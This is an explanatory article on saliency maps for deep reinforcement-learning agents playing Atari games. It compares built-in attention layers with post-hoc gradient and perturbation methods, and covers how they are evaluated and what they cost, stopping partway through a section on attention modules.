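# Built-in attention and post-hoc saliency maps in deep reinforcement-learning agents

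## What is a saliency map of a reinforcement-learning agent, and how can one be obtained?

A saliency map scores each part of a neural network's input by its importance to the network's output. Researchers usually draw it as a heat map over the input image, so that the most important pixels stand out. They first made saliency maps for image classifiers, which take in a photograph and return a label. Since the mid-2010s they have also made them for deep reinforcement-learning agents, which repeatedly take in a view of their surroundings and return an action.

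There are two ways to get a saliency map of an agent. Its designers can include an attention layer, a part of the network that computes a weight for each region of the image, and display those weights. Researchers can also compute a map for an agent that is already trained, either from the derivative of its output or by blurring parts of the image and measuring how much the output changes. The two kinds of map look similar, and people tend to read both as showing what the agent is looking at, but how accurate that is depends on how the agent works.

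### An agent that plays from pixels

At each time step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes its environment, picks an action and receives a reward. Training adjusts the agent to raise the discounted return, $R_t = \sum_{\tau \ge t} \gamma^{\tau-t} r_\tau$, where $r_\tau$ is the reward at step $\tau$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

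Saulières (2026) notes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that most experiments on saliency maps for agents use Atari 2600 games. The observation is the screen, and the reward is the change in the game's score. Software usually processes the screen images before the agent receives them, as Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) describe in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*. It shrinks each colour frame from 160×210 pixels to 84×84 and converts it to greyscale. From every four successive frames, it keeps two and merges them by taking the larger value at each pixel. It then stacks four merged images into one input, a block of 84×84×4 numbers that draws on eight frames of the game.

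Frames are stacked to show motion. A single frame of Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) classes frame stacking as one remedy for partial observability, in which a single observation omits information the agent needs. The other common remedy is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step.

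The input then passes through convolutional layers. A convolution slides a small grid of learned weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels underneath by the weights and adds up the products. The sums form a new, usually smaller image called a feature map. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves between positions, so a stride of 2 roughly halves the width and height. Later layers do the same to the feature maps of earlier ones, so each of their units (a unit is a single number in a feature map) depends on a larger patch of the original image, called its receptive field.

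The agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, by Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), for example, receive one 80×80 frame at a time and have four convolutional layers, each with 32 filters of 3×3 pixels and a stride of 2. The grid shrinks from 80 positions a side to 40, 20, 10 and finally 5, while the receptive field grows from 3 pixels across to 7, 15 and 31. Each unit in the last layer therefore responds to a patch more than a third as wide as the frame, and the patches of neighbouring units overlap by about half. A map read off such a layer will be coarse.

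The convolutional layers feed into layers without spatial structure, followed by the outputs. Greydanus and colleagues' agents output a policy, which gives a probability for each available action, and a value, which estimates the return still to come. Researchers call this design actor-critic, where the actor is the policy and the critic is the value. A deep Q-network (DQN) instead outputs one number per action, called the action value or Q-value.

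*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) relates three quantities. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The state value $V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions the policy would take. The advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average in that state.

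### Soft and hard attention

An attention layer usually comes right after the convolutional layers. *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues, 2015) introduced one of the first Atari agents with such a layer. The agent's convolutional layers reduce the screen to a 7×7 grid, with 256 numbers describing each of the 49 locations. A small attention network scores each location using those numbers and the agent's memory, and a spatial softmax turns the 49 scores into positive weights that sum to one. Because the scores depend on memory, the same frame can produce different weights after different histories.

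Soft attention multiplies the numbers at each location by that location's weight and adds up the results, so every location contributes at least a little. Hard attention treats the weights as probabilities, draws one location at random and passes on only the numbers there. Every step of soft attention has a derivative, so ordinary gradient descent can train the attention network along with the rest of the agent. Because a random draw has no derivative, Sorokin and colleagues had to train hard attention with a separate method that makes a location more probable when choosing it led to a higher return. The soft version scored higher on four of their five games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the hard version never learned to surface for air. The later agents with trainable attention that Nikulin and colleagues list all use soft attention.

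The softmax makes the weights sum to one on every frame, including frames where nothing on the screen has much effect on the choice of action. The map therefore shows how the weight is divided among locations, but it cannot show when the screen as a whole matters little.

### Where agents differ from image classifiers

For a classifier, "important" usually means important to the score of the predicted label. An agent has several outputs, which can depend on different pixels in the same frame. Wang and colleagues trained a network with separate streams for state value and advantage and computed a map for each on Enduro, a racing game. With no cars ahead, the value map was bright on the score display and the road, especially at the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was nearly blank because steering left or right made almost no difference. When a car was immediately in front,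 the advantage map also had bright regions. Greydanus and colleagues also drew separate maps for the policy and the value, and found that the brightest regions were generally very different.

A saliency map of a Q-value is ambiguous, because a Q-value combines the value of the state with the advantage of the action over the alternatives. Suppose an agent's Q-values are 50 for "left" and 51 for "right", and hiding an object lowers them to 40 and 41. The object looks very important if we measure the change in the Q-value of "right", but the gap between the actions is still 1 and the agent still goes right. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that users of saliency maps often ignore this ambiguity. They scored maps separately on state value and on advantage, and a method's performance depended considerably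 on which of the two they measured. A saliency map of an agent is therefore incomplete unless it is labelled with the output it explains.

An agent also differs from a classifier in that its actions change what it sees next, and the reward for a good move may arrive long after the move. Huber and colleagues note that the delayed reward behind a decision may not be discernible in the current state, in which case no saliency map of the current frame can show it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) report in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that people nonetheless often use the maps as evidence about an agent's internal representations and its behaviour over many frames, beyond which pixels mattered in a single frame.

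Memory also makes saliency maps harder to interpret. Greydanus and colleagues made their maps by blurring only the newest frame, but their agents also have an LSTM, a recurrent layer that carries a vector of 256 numbers from each step to the next. In Pong, while the agent was lining up a winning shot, the map was bright on its own paddle and almost dark everywhere else, including on the ball. They suggest that the ball moves so predictably that the agent hardly needs to check it every frame. That is plausible, but it means that the ball can be dark on the map and still matter to the shot, because its earlier positions are already in memory. They also ran a rough test of memory itself, shrinking the memory vector by 1% and measuring how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, it changed most just before the ball met the paddle. They call this result preliminary, since the policy might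 be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

### Post-hoc and built-in maps

Nikulin and colleagues divide work on interpreting deep networks into post-hoc and built-in saliency. Post-hoc techniques are applied to a trained model without changing the model or its training. Built-in techniques make the model interpretable by adding a component to it, usually an attention layer that is trained with the rest of the model.

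Post-hoc maps of agents are mainly of two types. Gradient maps use the derivative of an output with respect to the input or an inner layer, so they require access to the network's internals. Perturbation maps record how much the output changes when parts of the input are altered. Huber and colleagues consider the main advantage of perturbation maps to be that they need only inputs and outputs, so the same procedure works on any agent. Huber and colleagues also describe a smaller family that passes relevance backwards through the network by modified rules. A built-in map needs no such procedure, because the agent computes the attention weights each time it acts. However, somebody has to design and train the agent with the attention layer in it, and the layer may change how well the agent plays.

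The distinction between built-in attention and post-hoc saliency maps is not always clear. Attention weights lie on a small grid, such as 7×7, so researchers have to choose how to spread them over the pixels of the screen. Nikulin and colleagues draw the receptive field of each unit with a brightness proportional to its weight. Their list of built-in methods also includes some agents that have a trained attention layer but whose designers drew the maps with a gradient technique. Those maps are post-hoc, and it would be a mistake to count them as evidence about attention weights.

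Both kinds belong to explainable reinforcement learning, which aims to make agents' behaviour understandable. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts them by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action) and by how they do it. He places saliency maps among the methods that explain a single action by rating the features of the current state. He counts 32 works that use them: 15 with attention, 10 with perturbation and 7 with gradients. The attention count is slightly high, because it includes a 2019 method by Huber, Schiller and colleagues that the later benchmark by Huber and colleagues classes as a backward-relevance method. Only 13 works in the survey explain sequences, although agents, unlike classifiers, act in sequence. Saulières suspects that researchers neglect sequences because of habits carried over from work on classifiers.

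He uses "intrinsic" only for policies designed so that a person can follow them, such as a set of rules. An agent with an attention layer does not qualify, because only its attention weights can be inspected. The convolutions that feed the layer and the layers that turn its output into an action are as opaque as in any other deep network.

### Readable, faithful, explanatory

People who argue for saliency maps tend not to separate whether a person can read the map, whether it is faithful to the network, and whether it explains what the agent does. Echchahed and Castro, for example, list interpretability among the benefits of attention, saying that saliency maps give insight into the agent's focus and make its decisions easier to understand. This treats a readable map as an explanation and assumes that the map is faithful to the network.

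Testing whether saliency maps are readable requires experiments with people. Greydanus and colleagues trained one Breakout agent to cheat by adding pixels at the top of the screen that encoded an expert's choice of action. A control agent got random pixels in the same place, and the two played almost identically. Of 31 students who watched videos of both, 11 said the control agent had the more robust strategy. After they watched the same videos with saliency maps, 18 did. The group was small, and everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second look may have helped some of them. Still, participants who changed their minds generally gave the correct reason, that the cheating agent attended mainly to "the green dots".

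Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what actually determines the network's output. Asking viewers cannot establish this, and Huber and colleagues warn that user studies alone may measure only how convincing the maps look. Researchers often adjust the settings of perturbation methods, such as the size of the blurred patch, by hand until the maps look reasonable, which selects for maps that match their expectations. Agreement with human players shows that a map resembles human judgement, but the network may be using something else. Conversely, a faithful map may not look convincing. A plain gradient map has an exact mathematical meaning, but Greydanus and colleagues took up blurring because they found such maps so hard to interpret.

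Even a clear and faithful saliency map covers only one output on one frame, which is not enough to explain an agent's behaviour. For example, strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks, so that the ball bounces above the wall and scores quickly. If the map is bright on the gap and covering the gap changes the output, the gap matters to that output on that frame. Saying that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels is a broader claim about what the network has learned and what it would do in frames not yet examined. It implies that a gap elsewhere in the wall should light up in the same way. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks so that the gap moved to the other side, the saliency pattern did not move with it.

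## How do gradient and perturbation methods map an agent after training?

Gradient and perturbation maps differ mainly in the size of the input change they are based on. A gradient map predicts the effect of a vanishingly small change, while a perturbation map measures the effect of a large one.

### Gradient maps

The simplest gradient map is the Jacobian map, which consists of the derivative of one output with respect to every pixel. The Enduro maps of Wang and colleagues are of this kind, with the advantage taken for the action that the network rated highest:

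$$M_V = \left|\nabla_s \hat V(s;\theta)\right|, \qquad M_A = \left|\nabla_s \hat A\big(s, \arg\max_{a}\hat A(s,a);\theta\big)\right|$$

Here $s$ is the stack of input frames, $\theta$ is the trained weights, and hats mark the network's estimates. Each map has the same dimensions as the input, so a stack of four frames gives four pictures. The absolute value removes the sign, so a pixel that would raise the estimated value if brightened looks the same as one that would lower it.

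Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, explain the derivative as the slope of a straight-line approximation. Close to a given frame, $Q(s,a) \approx w^{\top}s + b$, where $w$ is the derivative of $Q$ at that frame. If $w$ is 3 for some pixel, brightening it by 0.01 raises the Q-value by about 0.03. The approximation holds only for small changes, and removing a ball from the screen is a large one. Suppose a network's output rises with an object's brightness until the brightness reaches 1, then stays flat. If the object's brightness is 2, the derivative is zero even though deleting the object would change the output a great deal, which researchers call saturation.

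Jacobian maps also tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that the derivative fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person. They moved an image classifier's input a tiny distance, too small to see, and the derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially along the way. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image several times and average the resulting maps:

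$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, which measures average sensitivity in a neighbourhood of the image. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports the clearest maps when the noise's standard deviation, $\sigma$, was 10–20% of the image's range of brightness, and little change beyond 50 samples. The improvement was largest for objects on a uniform background, which is promising for Atari screens, but the paper tested only classifiers and judged the maps by eye. It also raises the possibility that the speckle in unsmoothed maps is real because the network depends on scattered pixels. In that case, smoothing would make the map easier to read but less faithful to the network.

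Grad-CAM avoids the speckle by working at a coarser scale. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, differentiate the chosen output $y^c$ with respect to the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer. They average the derivatives over all $Z$ locations to get one weight per feature map, and then add up the weighted feature maps:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

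ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the map keeps only locations that contribute positively to the output $y^c$. For an agent, this output can be the Q-value of an action. The last convolutional layer in Wang and colleagues' network has 64 feature maps of 7×7 locations, so the saliency map has only 49 cells.

The averaging step suits classifiers better than agents. A cat gets the same label anywhere in a photograph, but a ball counts for or against moving left depending on which side of the paddle it is on. If one feature map detects the ball, its derivatives for the action "left" can be positive on one side of the grid and negative on the other. They can then cancel in the average, and the ball almost disappears from the saliency map.

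Guided backpropagation modifies the backward pass that computes the derivatives, discarding negative values at each ReLU. The resulting pictures are sharp, but their values are no longer derivatives of the output, so their meaning is less clear.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divides the output score among the pixels. It works backwards one layer at a time, and each unit passes its share of the score to the units that fed it. As *What is relevant in a text document?* explains, the shares in every layer should add up to the original score. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* gives a common version of the rule:

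$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\big)}\,R_j^{(l+1)}$$

$R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $z_{ij}$ is unit $i$'s contribution to unit $j$, which equals unit $i$'s activation times the connecting weight. The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by numbers close to zero but causes a small loss of relevance.

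Relevance differs from sensitivity even in a simple network. Suppose the output is $y = 2x_1 + 3x_2$, with pixel values $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 0$. The derivatives are 2 and 3, so a Jacobian map is brighter at the second pixel. Relevance propagation with a negligible $\varepsilon$ assigns 10 to the first pixel and 0 to the second, because the second contributed nothing to the output of 10.

This is awkward for Atari games, where the black background has the value 0. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) applies the method to an Atari agent and therefore uses a different rule in the first layer, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, whatever the pixel values. In the example, the split becomes about 3.1 and 6.9, which reverses the order of the two pixels, so anyone reading such a map needs to know which rule produced it. *Attention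 Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same first-layer rule for Atari agents and a custom version of Pong.

### Perturbation maps

Greydanus and colleagues blur the newest frame $I_t$ around a point $(i,j)$ by mixing it with a blurred copy of itself:

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \big(1-M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t,\sigma_A)\odot M(i,j)$$

$A$ is a copy of the frame, blurred with a Gaussian of width $\sigma_A = 3$ pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask $M(i,j)$ is a spot with a standard deviation of 5 pixels that is strongest at $(i,j)$ and fades with distance, so the altered frame has no hard edges. A grey square would also remove information, but it would add an object the agent has never seen.

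They run the agent on the altered frame and score the point by how much the policy and the value change:

$$S_\pi = \tfrac12\big\|\pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\|^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac12\big(V(I_{1:t})-V(I'_{1:t})\big)^2$$

$I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the newest frame altered. $\pi_u$ stands for the logits, the numbers that a softmax turns into action probabilities. The method uses logits because the probabilities gave less sharp maps. It repeats the procedure at every fifth pixel in each direction and interpolates between the results.

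Greydanus and colleagues describe the blur as adding uncertainty about where things are. Blurring a ball, for example, makes its position less certain. But blurring a uniformly black area leaves it black, so the interior of a large empty region scores zero even if the agent depends on its being empty.

Iyer and colleagues delete whole objects. They find each object by sliding a small template picture over the screen, paint it over with the background colour to get a new frame $s_o$, and compute

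$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

A positive $w$ means that the Q-value falls when the object disappears, so the object is good for the agent, and a negative $w$ marks a threat. The map can only include objects for which somebody supplied a template. In a readability test, 40 people watched clips of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether a set of maps came from the same clip. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

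Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, object that both scores fail to separate a feature's effect on the chosen action from its other effects. In one of their chess positions, removing the white queen lowers the value of every move by a similar amount. Both methods therefore mark the queen as important, although it plays no part in the tactic behind the chosen move. The problem is likely to be common in Atari agents too. Wang and colleagues found that a trained agent's average state value in Seaquest was about 15, while the values of the best and second-best actions differed by only about 0.04. A deletion that shifts all the Q-values by 1% would therefore change them by about 0.15, almost four times the difference between the top two actions.

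SARFA, the method of Puri and colleagues, combines two measurements. It first turns the Q-values into relative preferences with a softmax and measures how far the preference for the chosen action $\hat a$ drops:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

where $s'$ is the altered state. It then takes a softmax over the remaining actions only, before and after the change, and measures the difference between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero when they are identical. The saliency $S$ is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and a similarity $K$:

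$$K = \frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

In the earlier example, an agent has Q-values of 50 for "left" and 51 for "right", which fall to 40 and 41 when an object disappears. The object-masking score for "right" is 10. The squared-difference score of Greydanus and colleagues, applied to the Q-values, is 100. The softmax preference for "right" is 0.73 both before and after, so $\Delta p$ and the SARFA score are both zero.

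$K$ is meant to discount objects that mainly affect other actions, and this part of the method is easier to dispute. Suppose there is also an action "up" worth 50, and removing an object raises it to 52 while the rest stay the same. The preference for "right" drops from 0.58 to 0.24, $K$ is 0.75, and the SARFA score is 0.46. Without the discount, the score would have been 0.50, so the discount is mild. It is also unclear whether there should be a discount at all, because the object is the reason "up" is a bad idea, and without it the agent would go up. Puri and colleagues consider a pawn irrelevant when removing it only makes another move better, but a chess player might well mention that pawn when explaining the choice.

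The SARFA paper tested maps explaining moves by Stockfish, a strong chess engine, on 40 chess players. The players solved 57% of puzzles with no map, 72% with SARFA maps, 41% with maps made by the score of Greydanus and colleagues, and 25% with those of Iyer and colleagues. The paper's text calls the last kind marginally better than no map, which does not fit these figures. Since a good map of a strong player's move is a hint, the experiment shows that SARFA gives useful hints, but it does not test whether the maps are faithful to the engine.

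### Cost

An agent already runs its network forward once per decision, and the table shows what each map adds to that for one 84×84 frame. Probing every fifth pixel gives 17 positions in each direction, or $17 \times 17 = 289$ positions in total.

| Map | Extra passes through the network |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | none |
| Jacobian | 1 backward |
| Grad-CAM | 1 partial backward |
| Relevance propagation | 1 modified backward |
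| SmoothGrad, 50 samples | 50 forward, 50 backward |
| Object masking, $k$ objects | $k$ forward |
| Blur or SARFA at every fifth pixel | 289 forward |

Iyer and colleagues count $2k$ passes for their method, but the Q-value of the unaltered frame needs computing only once because it is the same for every object. Greydanus and colleagues' agents take 80×80 frames, so each frame needs 256 probes. Perturbation makes up a little of the extra computation when the agent has several outputs, because the same probes serve for the policy and the value, whereas a Jacobian map needs a separate backward pass for each.

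Huber and colleagues measured running times on a single graphics card. Blurring around every pixel took about 23 seconds per map, and blurring around every second pixel took about 6 seconds. At roughly 3 milliseconds per probe, a map with 289 probes would take about a second, and mapping every frame of a 2,000-frame episode this way would take about half an hour. That is fast enough for studying a recorded game, but too slow for a live display unless the probes run in parallel.

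### Gradient maps of agents, judged by eye

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared six gradient techniques on four agents in Breakout and Seaquest. The techniques were plain gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, and two new variants of Grad-CAM that use the guided backward pass. The researchers watched videos of the maps and called a highlight stable if it was visible on most frames.

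Plain gradients were too noisy to be of much use. Guided backpropagation gave the best and most stable results. Grad-CAM missed important regions, including the oxygen bar in Seaquest and the area where the ball breaks through the wall in Breakout, and its maps were often inverted, with everything highlighted except the objects. The best Grad-CAM maps came from the first convolutional layer, although Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last.

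The most convincing use of the maps was debugging. One Seaquest agent scored 3,000 to 3,500 points, about as much as a comparable agent, so its score gave no sign of a fault. But separate maps showed sensible highlights for the advantage stream and chaotic ones for the value stream. Rosynski and colleagues traced the problem to two programming errors: a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the streams.

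They also claim that maps can reveal learning early. One of the new Grad-CAM variants highlighted objects in Seaquest after 325 episodes, although rewards did not start to improve until about episode 1,500. But this result came from one agent, and the technique showed nothing once that agent was well trained, so a developer relying on it would have concluded that the agent had got worse.

The researchers found no sign that Grad-CAM highlights what matters to the particular action. It did not pick out the fish that the agent was about to avoid or shoot, although they had expected it to. They suspect that averaging hides differences between actions.

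Rosynski and colleagues also dispute a well-known criticism of guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that, for image classifiers, the method works much like an edge detector and produces similar pictures whatever the network has learned. Rosynski and colleagues reply that their agents' maps varied with the quality of training. This is weak evidence, since none of the experiments they list repeats the test behind the criticism. They themselves compare the bands of positive and negative gradient around objects to a Laplace filter, a standard edge detector.

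### Randomising the network

The test of Adebayo and colleagues replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back towards the input. After each layer, the experimenter draws a new map and compares it with the original. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal. If it barely changes, it must be showing something else, such as the outlines in the picture. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and the map can still emphasise the wrong places.

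Huber and colleagues ran this test on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with 1,000 states from each game. Besides the blur method and SARFA, they tested three general-purpose methods:

- Occlusion covers one small square at a time with a solid colour and measures the Q-value of the chosen action.
- RISE multiplies the frame by many random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the Q-value it leaves.
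- LIME divides the frame into patches of similar pixels, deletes random combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the Q-value from which patches remain.

Most of the maps changed as they should. The main exception was the blur method, whose maps changed comparatively little when the output layer, which has the most direct influence on the action, was randomised. To find out why, Huber and colleagues altered one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference. Scoring the change for the chosen action alone, instead of summing the changes over all actions, made the maps far more dependent on the weights. This measurement supports the objection of Puri and colleagues. LIME also looked bad on one of the three similarity measures, probably because its patches have the same edges whatever the network does.

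### Removing and restoring pixels

Input degradation tests whether the pixels a map highlights matter most. The experimenter destroys pixels in the map's order of importance, and the network's confidence should fall quickly if the map is accurate. Huber and colleagues used the reverse, called insertion, because deletion is too similar to how perturbation maps are made. They started with a fully destroyed frame and restored 84 pixels at a time, the most important first. They recorded the output for the original action at each step and used the area under the curve as the score, so higher is better.

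They ran four versions, destroying the frame with either black or random noise and tracking either the Q-value, which mostly reflects the state value, or the advantage. These are the mean scores for Ms. Pac-Man:

| Method | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
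| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Blur of Greydanus and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

No method does well on every metric. Occlusion does best on the Q-value and SARFA on the advantage, which fits what each was designed to measure. Huber and colleagues found that none of the SARFA maps they examined highlighted the score display, though the other methods' maps regularly did. The score is a good indication of how the game is going but doesn't help the agent decide where to move.

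The choice of occlusion colour matters as much as the choice of method. Black occlusion scores far higher than the other methods when the test also uses black, but worse than a random map when the test uses noise. Grey occlusion shows the opposite pattern. A perturbation map therefore shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of damage, even when the method uses blurring, which was meant to avoid this problem.

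The scores have other weaknesses. They vary widely from state to state, with a standard deviation of 3.2 for the 3.08 in the table. Breakout was an exception to the pattern, with LIME best on most measures. Some agents gave a completely destroyed frame a higher value than the real one, which makes a rising curve hard to interpret. Huber and colleagues also limited each method to settings that took at most three seconds per map. In their tuning runs, SARFA scored 7.03 with its best setting but 1.46 with the one that met the time limit, so the comparison may underestimate the slower methods.

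### Between post-hoc and built-in

Some methods learn to produce the map. Shi and colleagues' self-supervised interpretable network is trained on a finished agent, whose policy stays fixed. For each frame, the network outputs a mask that hides part of the image. It is trained to hide as much as possible while the agent still acts as it did on the full frame. The map is post-hoc, but the trained network produces it in a single pass. Unlike a perturbation map, it marks a region that is enough for the agent to choose the same action, so when two objects carry the same information, the mask can leave one out.

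Saliency-guided Q-networks use gradient maps while the agent is still learning. At each training step, the method computes a gradient map of the Q-value, keeps the brightest pixels and hides the others. It then penalises the network if hiding them changes the Q-value. This is meant to train the agent to ignore distracting backgrounds. Because gradient maps are used in training, a tidy map of the trained agent is partly a result of the training objective.

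## How does an attention layer over image features produce a map?

A built-in map shows the weights that an attention layer assigns to the locations in a grid of image features. The layer multiplies the features by these weights and passes the result to the layers that choose an action. The design is still in use. For example, *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) combines an attention mask with either a dueling or an actor-critic agent.

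Let $v_i$ be the list of feature values at location $i$ in a grid of $L$ locations. The layer computes

$$x_i = g(v_i), \qquad w_i = f(x_1,\dots,x_L)_i, \qquad u_i = w_i v_i$$

Here $g$ is a small network that gives each location a score $x_i$, and $f$ turns the scores into positive weights $w_i$. Some agents pass the whole grid of weighted features $u_i$ to the next layer. Others use sum-pooling, which adds the $u_i$ into a single vector and discards their layout.

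Nobody labels the important objects for the attention layer. It learns from the same training loss $J$ as the rest of the agent, through the derivative

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i} = v_i \cdot \frac{\partial J}{\partial u_i}$$

Gradient descent therefore raises the attention weight at a location when stronger features there would lower the loss. The loss depends only on how well the agent predicts or collects reward, so nothing in training favours a map that people can read.

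How much a location passes on depends on its feature values as well as its attention weight. A location with a weight of 0.8 and a feature value of 0.1 passes on 0.08, while a location with a weight of 0.1 and a feature value of 5 passes on 0.5. A map of the weights would be much brighter at the first location, even though the second passes on more.

### Softmax weights that depend on memory

The Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network of Sorokin and colleagues receives one frame at a time and relies on an LSTM to remember earlier ones. Its attention layer computes

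$$x_{t,i} = a^{\top}\tanh\big(A v_{t,i} + W h_{t-1} + b\big) + c, \qquad w_{t,i} = \frac{e^{x_{t,i}}}{\sum_j e^{x_{t,j}}}, \qquad z_t = \sum_i w_{t,i}\, v_{t,i}$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the LSTM's output from the previous step, and $a$, $A$, $W$, $b$ and $c$ are learned. The pooled vector $z_t$ has 256 numbers. It goes into the LSTM, whose new output $h_t$ determines the Q-values and also enters the attention scores at the next step. The memory therefore has to hold what the agent needs for choosing both its next action and its next attention weights.

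The memory term $Wh_{t-1}$ is the same at every location, so without the tanh it would add the same number to every score, and the softmax would cancel it. The tanh lets memory change which features get a high score, but memory cannot pick out a location directly, because two locations with identical features get identical weights whatever is in memory.

Sorokin and colleagues show a Seaquest sequence in which the map is brightest on the oxygen gauge and then on the submarine as it rises to the surface. Memory may have caused this shift, but the screen was also changing, so we can't tell from this sequence alone.

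Sum-pooling makes it harder for the agent to locate objects. If a ball produced the same features on the left of the screen as on the right, and the rest of the screen looked the same, $z_t$ would be identical. $z_t$ preserves position only if the features encode it. They may well do so, because each location covers a wide patch of the screen, and its features can describe a ball together with a nearby wall.

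Pooling makes the network smaller because the next layer receives 256 numbers instead of $49 \times 256 = 12{,}544$. For Seaquest, the soft-attention agent has 845,171 parameters, about half the 1,693,362 in an ordinary deep Q-network.

The agent's best average score in Seaquest was 7,263, compared with 1,284 for the ordinary network, but in Breakout it scored 11, compared with 241. Sorokin and colleagues suspected that it did badly in Breakout because they had trained its memory over too few steps at a time. Increasing the number from four to ten helped somewhat, but the agent still did worse than the ordinary network. Loss of position may also have contributed, since Breakout depends on where the ball is relative to the paddle, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Nikulin and colleagues built a version without recurrent memory that still used sum-pooling, and it scored 601 in Breakout,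 close to their baseline's 618.

The hard-attention version uses the same softmax weights as probabilities for drawing one location $i_t$. Sorokin and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a standard method for networks that make random choices:

$$\Delta\theta \propto R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(i_t \mid v_t, h_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the attention network, $\pi$ is the probability of drawing location $i_t$, and $R_t$ is the return that followed.

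Returns vary a lot between attempts, which makes this kind of training unstable. Sorokin and colleagues therefore replaced $R_t$ with the difference between two estimates of it. They also used the soft weighted sum instead of a random draw about half the time, and initialized the convolutional layers with weights from the trained soft-attention agent. Because the hard-attention agent was partly trained with soft attention, comparing the two agents doesn't fully separate the effects of each kind of attention.

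In hard attention, every location influences which one is drawn, because the softmax compares them all, but only the drawn location's features enter the pooled vector. A hard-attention map therefore seems to support a stronger claim than a soft one, though it doesn't show that the other locations had no influence. Features from earlier draws may also still be in memory.

### Two score maps in one layer

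*Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2018) adds an attention layer, called a region-sensitive module, to Rainbow, a deep Q-network that combines several earlier improvements. The convolutional layers produce a 7×7 grid with 64 numbers at each location. The agent scales each location's numbers to a vector of length 1, so the overall strength of the features does not affect the attention score. If the agent also applies the attention weights to these scaled vectors, as the paper's equations imply, the weight alone determines how strong a signal each location passes on.

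A small network then gives each location two scores, which form two separate score maps. It does this with 1×1 convolutions, which process each location on its own, without looking at its neighbours. A softmax or a sigmoid turns the score maps into weight maps $P_1$ and $P_2$. The layer multiplies the feature grid $I$ by each map and adds the results:

$$F = P_1 \otimes I + P_2 \otimes I = (P_1 + P_2) \otimes I$$

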